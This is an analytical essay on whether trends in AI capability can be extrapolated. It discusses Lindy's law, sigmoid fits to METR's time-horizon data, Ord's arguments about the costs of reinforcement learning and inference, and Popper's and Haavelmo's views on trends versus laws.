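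Estimates of when AGI will arrive have become earlier in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two rounds a year apart. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement among the three methods strengthens the signal, but add that the methods share significant limitations.

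The agreement counts for more if the trends could fail separately. Suppose two trends each have a 22% chance of breaking within two years. The chance that both break is about 5% if the causes are unrelated, but could be as high as 22% if they share a cause. Benchmark scores and revenue both come from the same few companies' models, and the forecasters in Sarma's review can all see the same benchmark results. Their agreement is good evidence that recent progress is real, since an error in METR's tasks would not make customers spend more. It is much weaker evidence that progress will continue, because a stall in the underlying models would affect all of them at once.

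The revenue series is also poorly suited to straight-line extrapolation. JoshYou, a commenter on Schubert's essay, noted that Anthropic's revenue had tripled in one quarter of 2026, about an 80-fold rate over a full year. Extending that to December would give about $800 billion a year. JoshYou thought such a projection would be stupid, but still expected revenue to more than double annually. Schubert also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which economists' forecasts did not match the trends. They expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, even if AI outperformed top humans in research by 2030. Schubert gives this less weight because he doubts that they had thought the scenario through.

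### Lindy's law as a default

Alexander accepts that the best forecast comes from understanding the process. For a forecaster who doesn't, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted t₀ years, then

P(it lasts at least t more years) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Alexander dates the scaling of language models from 2019, so the trend is seven years old (t₀ = 7). The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends within two years is 22%. The median remaining duration is seven years.

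He applies the same rule to the wait for a new paradigm. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of waiting at least three more years for an equally large advance is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes sooner. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates from 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. Someone who thinks AGI needs such an advance should therefore take seriously the possibility that it arrives around 2030.

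The usual derivation comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Suppose a process has lasted t₀ years, and the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its total life T. The probability that no more than a fraction x of that life has passed is then x. The process lasts at least t more years if t₀/T is no larger than t₀/(t₀ + t), so the probability of this is t₀/(t₀ + t). Gott first used the idea in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He predicted that it would stand for another 2.7 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later.

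Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, showed the flaw in the derivation. In a random sample of things in progress, half are in the first half of their lives, but this doesn't give any particular one a 50% chance of doubling its age, because its age is itself informative. Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, he could expect to gain $3,000 in total. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

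Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a derivation that does not need a random moment. Suppose that a trend has a constant rate k of breaking, that nobody knows k, and that every value from zero to some maximum K seems equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving to time t is the average of e^(−kt) over those values:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1 / (Kt) when Kt is large

Dividing S(t₀ + t) by S(t₀) gives t₀/(t₀ + t) again. Each year without a break is evidence that k was low all along, but it does not make the trend sturdier. That evidence is a more sensible reason to trust an old trend than the claim that 2026 is a random year, because people tend to ask how long AI progress will last when it has become striking or when something has cast doubt on it.

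But Ord's version has conditions too. If k cannot be close to zero, the effect fades with time, and if the rate of breaking rises exponentially, the effect disappears. Human mortality rises exponentially with age, so a 90-year-old should not expect another 90 years. The rate at which AI trends break might rise in a similar way, because a trend that needs five times as much compute every year quickly approaches any fixed limit on money or electricity.

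### The choice of start date

Applying the rule requires an age, which depends on what counts as the same process. The table applies the rule to five possible starting points, as of May 2026.

| Process | Start | Age (years) | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | 1.7 | 55% | 75% |
| Scaling of language models | 2019 | 7 | 22% | 42% |
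| Transformers | 2017 | 9 | 18% | 36% |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 16 | 11% | 24% |
| Growth of training compute | 1952 | 74 | 3% | 6% |

The two-year figure ranges from 3% to 55%, and the rule doesn't determine which row to use. Alexander says that the 2019 start date for the scaling era is somewhat arbitrary, and that a trend's age should be counted from its last change of shape. If reasoning models changed the slope in 2024, his method would use the first row, and another change within two years would be more likely than not.

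His list of landmarks raises a similar difficulty for estimating the wait until the next paradigm. It runs from neural networks in the 1950s to the multi-layer perceptron (a network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. The last four gaps are 43, seven, five and two years. Advances may be speeding up, or smaller advances may only look like landmarks because they are recent. Either way, the gaps provide information about waiting times, and Ord notes that Gott's argument for the rule depends on knowing nothing else at all.

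Even with an agreed start date, the prediction is very loose. For a seven-year-old process, the rule's 95% range for the remaining life runs from about nine weeks to 273 years. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth would plateau, slow or accelerate when the trend ends, so Alexander's 22% is not the chance of a slowdown.

### Must critics offer a model or accept a default?

Alexander replies that critics who claim to understand the process should say how fast they expect data centres and algorithms to improve, and where existing models of AI progress went wrong. Those who instead treat AI as a black box should explain why they don't use Lindy's law as their default. He also lists forecasters who predicted a levelling-off too soon. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would flatten, and official forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to stop. *Empiricists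 vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, gives an example from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend on the same day that University of Pennsylvania researchers posted a preprint arguing that METR's curve was about to flatten.

These cases show that the timing of a slowdown is hard to predict, but Alexander chose them because the forecasters were wrong. World population also looked exponential for a long time, yet its growth rate peaked about sixty years ago, and the total has since risen in nearly a straight line. A fair test would use trends that someone chose without knowing how they turned out.

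It is reasonable to demand a model from a critic who names a date for the plateau. The demand is less reasonable when it treats full understanding and total ignorance as the only options, since most forecasters are somewhere in between. Caves accepts Gott's rule when a process has no identifiable time scales, but says that human institutions and creations usually have them. AI has some, since Alexander himself reports that forecasters who study the inputs think scaling can continue at its current rate for another few years. Lindy's law assumes no such knowledge, so a forecaster who believes them can't use it.

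The default rule also doesn't support long extrapolations. With Alexander's start date, it gives the trend a 7/17 chance, or 41%, of lasting ten more years. If someone extends today's line to 2036, the rule implies that the trend is more likely than not to end before then, even before considering any particular obstacle.

### Flat stretches and the AI winters

Supporters of extrapolation often describe progress as a stack of S-curves, in which a new method takes off as the previous one levels out. The trouble is that a stack of S-curves implies nothing about the length of the flat stretches in between. Suppose that each method adds A points to a capability index before it is exhausted, and that a new one arrives every Δ years. The average slope is then

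slope = A / Δ

If each method adds 28 points and a new method arrives every two years, the index rises by 14 points a year, about the recent rate for the ECI. If the next method took six years to arrive, the average over that period would be below five points a year, even though each method still added 28 points. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that Δ will stay the same.

Critics cite the AI winters as proof that the gaps can be long. Funding and interest collapsed in these periods, usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. Defenders reply that performance can keep improving when enthusiasm fades, and that the winters are hard to see in a graph of how well computers played chess. The single trend that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to training compute before 2010 also continues through both winters, though it is based on few systems.

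Chess is one narrow task, however, and chess programs could benefit from faster chips even without new ideas about intelligence. No index like the ECI covers those decades, so nobody can check whether computers' general abilities stalled. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the argument from steady inputs. If chess programs kept improving while money and researchers left AI, something else kept the trend going, most likely the general market for faster computers.

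Laboratories today have far more compute, staff and untested proposals than researchers had in 1974 or 1987, which is the best reason to expect a shorter gap next time. But much of their funding depends on investors who expect progress to continue. Those investors would probably stay through a gap of a few months, as Alexander imagines, but a gap of several years might drive them away, and the laboratories would then lose the resources that were supposed to shorten it.

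## The view that each method has its own ceiling

Steady growth can also come from a few separate bursts of improvement, each of which runs out. On this view, the METR trend may be real but near its end, because the methods that produced it are levelling off and there is no guarantee that new ones will follow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) built this idea into a model and fitted it to METR's time horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a University of Pennsylvania preprint. It appeared on the day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that were still on the exponential trend. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a different reason to expect a ceiling, based on what reasoning models cost to train and run.

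### How separate ceilings can look like steady growth

Ge and colleagues assume that the technologies behind AI multiply each other's effects. Reasoning training is worth little without a strong pretrained model, and a strong pretrained model can do much more once it has learned to reason. In the simplest version, capability at time x is the product of k components:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where α ≥ 2

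Each component is a sigmoid. It is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling, and the inflection points come α units of time apart. Ge and colleagues prove that the product passes through three phases:

- For x ≤ 0, f(x) lies between one fifth of e^(kx) · e^(−αk(k+1)/2) and the whole of it, so growth is exponential.
- Between x = jα and x = (j+1)α, for j from 0 to k − 1, f(x) lies between (1/20) · e^(−α(k−j+1)(k−j)/2) and e^(−α(k−j−1)(k−j)/2). Growth is still fast, but its rate falls as one component after another levels off.
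- For x ≥ kα, f(x) lies between 1/4 and 1, so capability can rise at most fourfold after the last inflection point.

With two components and α = 4, the function is f(x) = σ(x − 4) · σ(x − 8).

| x | σ(x − 4) | σ(x − 8) | f(x) | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.00034 | 0.0000060 | |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 0.0090 | about 1,500-fold |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 55-fold |
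| 12 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2-fold |

By x = 8, capability on this curve has risen about 80,000-fold, and barely one more doubling remains. A third component could prevent the plateau, but if its effect began only after x = 8, the earlier part of the curve would not show it. Ge and colleagues therefore read METR's forecast as a prediction that breakthroughs will keep arriving. They call that reasonable, because breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but not guaranteed.

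In percentage terms, the growth of this product can only slow down. Each component that has not yet levelled off adds about 1 to the growth rate, so in the example the rate drops from 2 to 1 and then to 0. The theorem alone therefore cannot reproduce the growth of the horizons, which sped up. According to METR, horizons on the task suite that Ge and colleagues used doubled every 196 days over the whole record but every 109 days from 2024 on.

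The version they fitted to the data can, because reasoning enters it only when reasoning models do:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and d is the model's release date. Base capability b and reasoning capability r are both sigmoid functions of d, with r set to zero for models without reasoning training. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much b and r contribute.

### The fits to METR's data

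Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They first fitted a single sigmoid to all 15 and found its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months in the past. In the two-part model, the inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning capability. They conclude that gains from pretraining were already fading when the first reasoning models appeared, and that reasoning kept the growth going.

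They compared the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the fitted and measured horizons. The reported values make sense only if they are in minutes squared, since the longest horizon in the data was under three hours. The last column gives the square root of each value, which is roughly the typical gap in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
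|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |

The ranking is weak evidence for a plateau. Ge and colleagues scored each curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it. A curve with more parameters usually does better on such a test, and the two-part model with sigmoids has six, compared with two for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues also chose the single sigmoid to minimise this error, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. They acknowledge both problems and say the comparison is not fair.

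Measuring errors in raw minutes also makes the fit depend almost entirely on the latest models. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while a tenfold miss on GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds, adds less than 0.1. The single sigmoid can therefore fit the early years very badly with almost no increase in the sum of squares. In a rough reconstruction, a sigmoid that has its inflection point in June 2025, levels off at 200 minutes and passes through GPT-4o's 9 minutes in May 2024 would give GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.0002 seconds, which is too short by a factor of ten thousand.

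In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR objects to S-curves because the early part of a sigmoid looks exponential, so small differences in the data can move the fitted ceiling a great deal. This objection assumes that the slowdown has not begun, which Ge and colleagues dispute.

They say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. A version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, has a firmer subtitle but keeps the same disclaimer in its abstract.

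### Later readings and the single sigmoid

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so later models can test the single sigmoid's prediction. On the original task suite, METR measured 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. The curve should therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, and it should never rise much above 200.

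| Model | METR added it | Original suite (minutes) | Enlarged suite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 | 320 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 719 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling, and METR had published its estimate for that model seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That estimate alone would not refute the curve, because its 95% interval on the original suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. The two suites are not equivalent, but even if the new one lengthened every horizon by 55%, as it did for GPT-5, the ceiling would be about 310 minutes, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander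 listed this paper first among premature sigmoids, because the next model was far off its curve.

METR's figures are uncertain enough to matter here. The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has human timings for only five of them. The new tasks also lowered the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for newer models, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days without any new model being added.

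In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fit. The software had penalised steep curves, so each model's success rate appeared to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. For the strongest models, this overestimated the task length at which success falls to 50%. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The table's figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the others date from January.

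The same analysis tried other reasonable choices, most of which lowered recent horizons further. Different curve shapes reduced them by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 719 to 431 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research-engineering problems. The fit is also oddly sensitive to easy tasks. When METR replaced the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve could then drop more steeply.

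Of these changes, only a correction for errors in the human task times might by itself bring Opus 4.6 below 310 minutes. METR thinks this correction could lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, but the range it gives is 0 to 60%. A 60% reduction would put Opus 4.6 at about 290 minutes. Several changes together could also bring it below 310 minutes, although some of them would lower the older measurements too, and therefore the ceiling.

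*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found doubling times more dependable than the horizons themselves. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplied all horizons equally would also multiply the sigmoid's ceiling, so the sigmoid would still fail.

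### Has the two-part model failed too?

The two-part model needs a separate test because its projection stays close to METR's original seven-month doubling until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that. Extending that doubling from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of about 230 minutes for early February 2026, a third of what METR measured for Opus 4.6. Both the two-part model and METR's original exponential were too low, so this measurement does not favour either model.

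The model's ceiling offers a better test. After reasoning capability passes its inflection point in June 2026, it can at most double, and base capability, which passed its inflection point in 2024, can grow by less than that. The horizon can therefore rise less than fourfold from its June value. The seven-month trend puts that value at about 350 minutes, so the ceiling is below 1,400 minutes, or 23 hours. If base capability had almost levelled off by June, the ceiling would be nearer 12 hours, which Opus 4.6 had already reached in February. These figures are approximate, and the change of suite could raise them by half.

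Measuring horizons around that ceiling soon became difficult. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The task suite was nearing the limit of what it could measure just before the slowdown that the two-part model predicted.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

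A separate METR investigation of Anthropic also found no plateau. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores for Anthropic's models on its own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This result covers one company, and its latest models were unreleased.

The levelling-off of base capability also looks doubtful. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of OpenAI's September 2026 model without its written chain of reasoning. The estimated horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, whereas the same testers' median forecast, from data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate is imprecise because Astra scored near the top of the test's range. Astra has also had reinforcement learning, so its performance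 without written reasoning is not a clean measure of b. Still, under the fitted model base capability could not even have doubled after November 2024, and a result this far ahead of forecast does not suggest that base capability is close to its limit.

Some evidence from actual work points towards slower growth. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR extrapolations with data from inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for most of METR's tasks. A method could therefore approach its ceiling on poorly defined work while horizons on checkable tasks continued to rise. The two-part model cannot represent that difference because it has only one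 reasoning curve.

Part of the burst that Ge and colleagues attribute to reasoning may also come from METR's tasks. Measured horizons rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Much of that rise falls between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems.

### Ord's case that the reasoning gain was partly one-off

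Ge and colleagues attribute the plateau in base models to the prohibitive cost of scaling. Their only argument about reasoning models is that new technologies tend to improve fastest soon after they are introduced. Ord expects cost to limit reasoning models too. He argues that reinforcement learning was cheap only because it started at a very small scale, and that users pay for longer answers with every question.

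In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord separated the direct effect of training from the effect of longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens (word fragments) it wrote. He took the gap between the two models at equal length as the direct effect of the training and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

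| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (olympiad-style mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers on MATH used up to 30 times as many tokens, and so cost about 30 times as much. The split between training and longer answers is less clean than the percentages suggest, because the training made long answers useful. If two things work only together, there is no single correct way to divide their joint gain, and a developer could credit most of it to the training instead. Ord's figures, which come from one pair of models, are better evidence of what users must pay to get the gain than of what caused it.

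Ord's second argument concerns further training. In OpenAI's announcement of o1, a hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that, at half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 showed a similar rise, from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

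Only the early increases are cheap. Suppose that reinforcement learning begins at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold at each step:

| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in total from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Each step gives roughly the same benefit, which Ord equates with letting the model write three times as much. The first step takes 9% more compute and the third takes 450% more. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading laboratories were probably not far behind, and that after one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, this source would no longer offer gains for little extra compute.

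He also estimated that an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more reinforcement learning. Starting from Grok 4, that would take five new data centres for each processor in the existing data centre, and five years of the world's electricity. That would leave longer answers as the main way to turn compute into better results.

This claim is weaker than predicting a plateau. Capability could still rise, but a forecaster who extended the growth of 2024 and 2025 would be extrapolating partly from a one-time period when extra reinforcement learning cost almost nothing.

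### How lasting is the cost of longer answers?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepted much of this but disputed how long the burden lasts. A new capability may be expensive on release, but the cost of reaching the same level later falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

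Costs are falling partly because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips get cheaper. A task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years at the fastest rate of decline and $2,000 at the slowest. Epoch AI cautions that the decline could slow because very small models may never be capable enough. It also cautions that benchmarks overstate the abilities of models trained by imitation.

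Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a larger set of price data and also found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen very fast. But they say that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Both findings can be true because the price falls for scores that models have already reached, while reaching new scores often takes a more expensive model.

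Ord's argument is about reaching new levels of performance, so falling prices address only part of it. If costs at the frontier also fell by 5 to 10 times a year, a developer with a fixed budget could afford a hundred times more inference every two to three years, enough for another rise from 20% to 80% on a benchmark like Ord's. Epoch's evidence does not establish that frontier costs fall this fast, because it covers how fast others match a result, not how cheaply anyone can surpass it. In another analysis, Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing power to make frontier models more expensive while ordinary users moved to smaller, cheaper ones.

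Second, Epoch disputes the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the o1 charts, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study that Epoch cites, a newer method's results improved with added compute more than twice as fast as a standard method's, although at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a minor expense, so the early charts may understate what the method can do.

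A related question is whether AI agents are getting more expensive relative to people. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* points out that METR's chart leaves out the cost of the work. An agent that can do longer tasks is less useful if its price rises faster than the length of the tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that total compute per task would rise anyway as models took on larger tasks, just as people are paid more in total for larger tasks. Only extra compute for a task of the same size counts as inference scaling in Ord's sense. Redwood thinks this probably explains a minority of recent progress.

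In a companion piece, Redwood Research estimated that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as horizons have lengthened. If that is right, cost does not yet limit the METR trend, even if Ord is correct about the returns to reinforcement learning.

METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's faster progress since October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Better methods had evidently made up for any decline in the returns to extra compute, at least until October 2026.

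## The view that a trend without a law gives no warrant

Anyone who forecasts either continued AI progress or a plateau is betting on whether developers will find the next method in time. Some critics think the past record justifies neither forecast. In their view, a fitted curve gives good reason to expect the trend to continue only if the forecaster also knows what produces the curve and whether those causes will last.

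### Popper on laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known case for this view in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let scholars predict its course, and Marxism was one of his chief examples. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces long passages from the book.

Popper used the example of a breaking thread to explain what a law does. The law is that every thread of a certain structure breaks under more than one pound. The particular fact, which Popper called an initial condition, is that someone has hung a two-pound weight on one such thread. Together they imply that the thread will break. Without the weight, the thread would stay whole, but the law would still be true.

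A trend describes what happened in one place over one period. It may have causes that follow laws, but it lasts only while the particular conditions behind it last. Popper cited Marx's observation that societies tend to accumulate machines and factories, and noted that nobody should expect this to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought historicists forgot such conditions and treated trends as laws.

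Popper advised anyone who relies on a trend to keep imagining conditions under which it would disappear. For METR's time horizons, these might include flat spending, a shortage of chips, or a lack of new training problems with checkable answers. Alexander asks critics of extrapolation to explain why the trend should stop, but Popper would also have asked him which conditions must hold for it to continue.

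Popper also objected that history happens only once. A law has to pass tests on new cases, and a single process does not supply them. Someone who had seen only one caterpillar would not learn, however closely they watched it, that it was going to become a butterfly. The models on METR's chart are likewise successive points on one curve. Each new model tests whether the curve will last a few more months, but a forecaster would have to look at other technologies to learn whether curves of this kind usually last for decades.

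Prediction is still possible on this view. Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. A scientist can turn a conditional prediction into a prophecy by establishing that X will happen. Over long periods, this works only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because little disturbs the solar system and its motions repeat.

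The climate does not meet those requirements because people keep changing the atmosphere. Climate projections therefore depend on an assumed path for emissions. An AI forecaster could likewise assume a path for spending and chips, but would also need to know how capability responds to those inputs when methods change. That response depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made.

### Can anyone predict discoveries?

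Popper later added an argument about discovery, which he thought refuted historicism outright. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets it out in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
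4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

Step 1 clearly applies to AI, where progress consists largely of new knowledge about how to train models. The argument depends mainly on step 2, which Popper found convincing in itself, because people who knew today what they would discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. A researcher in 2017 who could have described exactly how to train a reasoning model would have invented one. Popper also claimed a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, according to Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*.

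This argument is persuasive about what will be discovered, but much less so about how fast. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Chip engineers in the 1970s could not have described the manufacturing methods of later decades, yet computing power per dollar kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Sustaining that growth has taken more and more effort, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the 1970s.

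How predictable the rate is depends on whether progress comes from many small discoveries or a few large ones. Suppose that discoveries arrive independently at an average of n a year and that each adds s points to a capability index. Then

average gain per year = n × s

typical variation as a share of the average = 1/√n

With 100 discoveries a year worth 0.14 points each, the index rises by 14 points in an average year, and most years fall within 1.4 points of that. With one discovery every two years worth 28 points, the index still averages 14 points a year, but 61% of years and 37% of two-year periods would bring no gain. A forecaster could therefore extrapolate safely in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

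Genewein and colleagues attribute past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. That would make the rate of gains fairly predictable, but reasoning training looks more like a single large discovery. Predictability also depends on discoveries being independent, and refinements of one method may all stop producing gains when that method reaches its limit.

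Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher much closer to Marx, doubted the argument for a different reason. In *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws*, Marcuse (1959) argued that knowledge changes history only once people accept it, which happens when it suits their society's needs and capabilities. Analysts may be able to study these even if they cannot foresee the ideas. Deep learning fits this account fairly well, since researchers had the method years before AlexNet and it spread when hardware and data made it worth using. If most large advances depend on resources in this way, forecasts of resources also help predict when advances will happen.

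Popper himself accepted that economists can predict certain developments under certain conditions. In McDonough's example, an economist might predict with fair confidence how a precisely specified tax cut will affect growth over the next 12 months, but not over the next 50 years. By the same standard, extending an AI trend by a year is much easier to defend than extending it to 2040.

The argument also does not support predictions of a plateau. A forecaster who says that reasoning models will reach a ceiling and nothing will replace them is predicting that researchers will fail to discover a successor, which is the kind of mistake Malthus made.

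Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and reform their businesses to prevent the revolution he predicted. Investors and governments can likewise react to METR's chart. Some may spend more because they expect the trend to continue, which helps sustain it, while others may restrict development. A climate forecast can influence emissions, but it does not change how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

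### Some relations survive more changes than others

Most useful relations fall between Popper's two categories, since few are either universal laws or mere descriptions of the past. The economist Trygve Haavelmo had already offered a graded version of the distinction in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He called a relation more autonomous if it would still hold under more changes elsewhere in the system.

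His example was a car on a flat, dry road. By testing it repeatedly, a driver can find an accurate relation between throttle position and top speed, which is good enough for driving. But the driver learns nothing from it about how the engine works, and the relation fails as soon as a part wears out or the road changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold in a broken car. The throttle relation has little autonomy because it depends on many other things staying the same.

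The neural network that learned cloud behaviour from one climate had little autonomy in this sense, because it failed in a much warmer climate where conservation of energy still held. The same test gives a rough ranking of the relations that climate and AI forecasters use.

| Relation | What would change it |
|---|---|
| Conservation of energy | Nothing known |
| Warming per W/m² of forcing | Different behaviour of clouds or ice, or a warmer deep ocean |
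| Capability per unit of training compute | A new training method, or a different split between pretraining and post-training |
| Capability by calendar date | Either of those changes, or slower growth in spending, chips, electricity or research staff |

Capability kept rising in 2025, although this ranking implies that the calendar trend should be the most fragile. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 that year with probably less training compute. Haavelmo's car can explain this if the driver watches the speedometer and presses the throttle harder on a hill. The car then keeps the same speed even though the old relation between throttle and speed no longer holds. AI developers also adjust when one way of improving models becomes too expensive. Their adjustments could keep the calendar trend steadier than any of the relations underlying it, until they have no room left to adjust.

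Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why such adjustments cause trouble for forecasters. His paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* argued that relations in economic data partly reflect people's decisions, and that people decide differently when the rules change. One of his examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In a simplified version,

u = u* − 0.5 (π − πᵉ)

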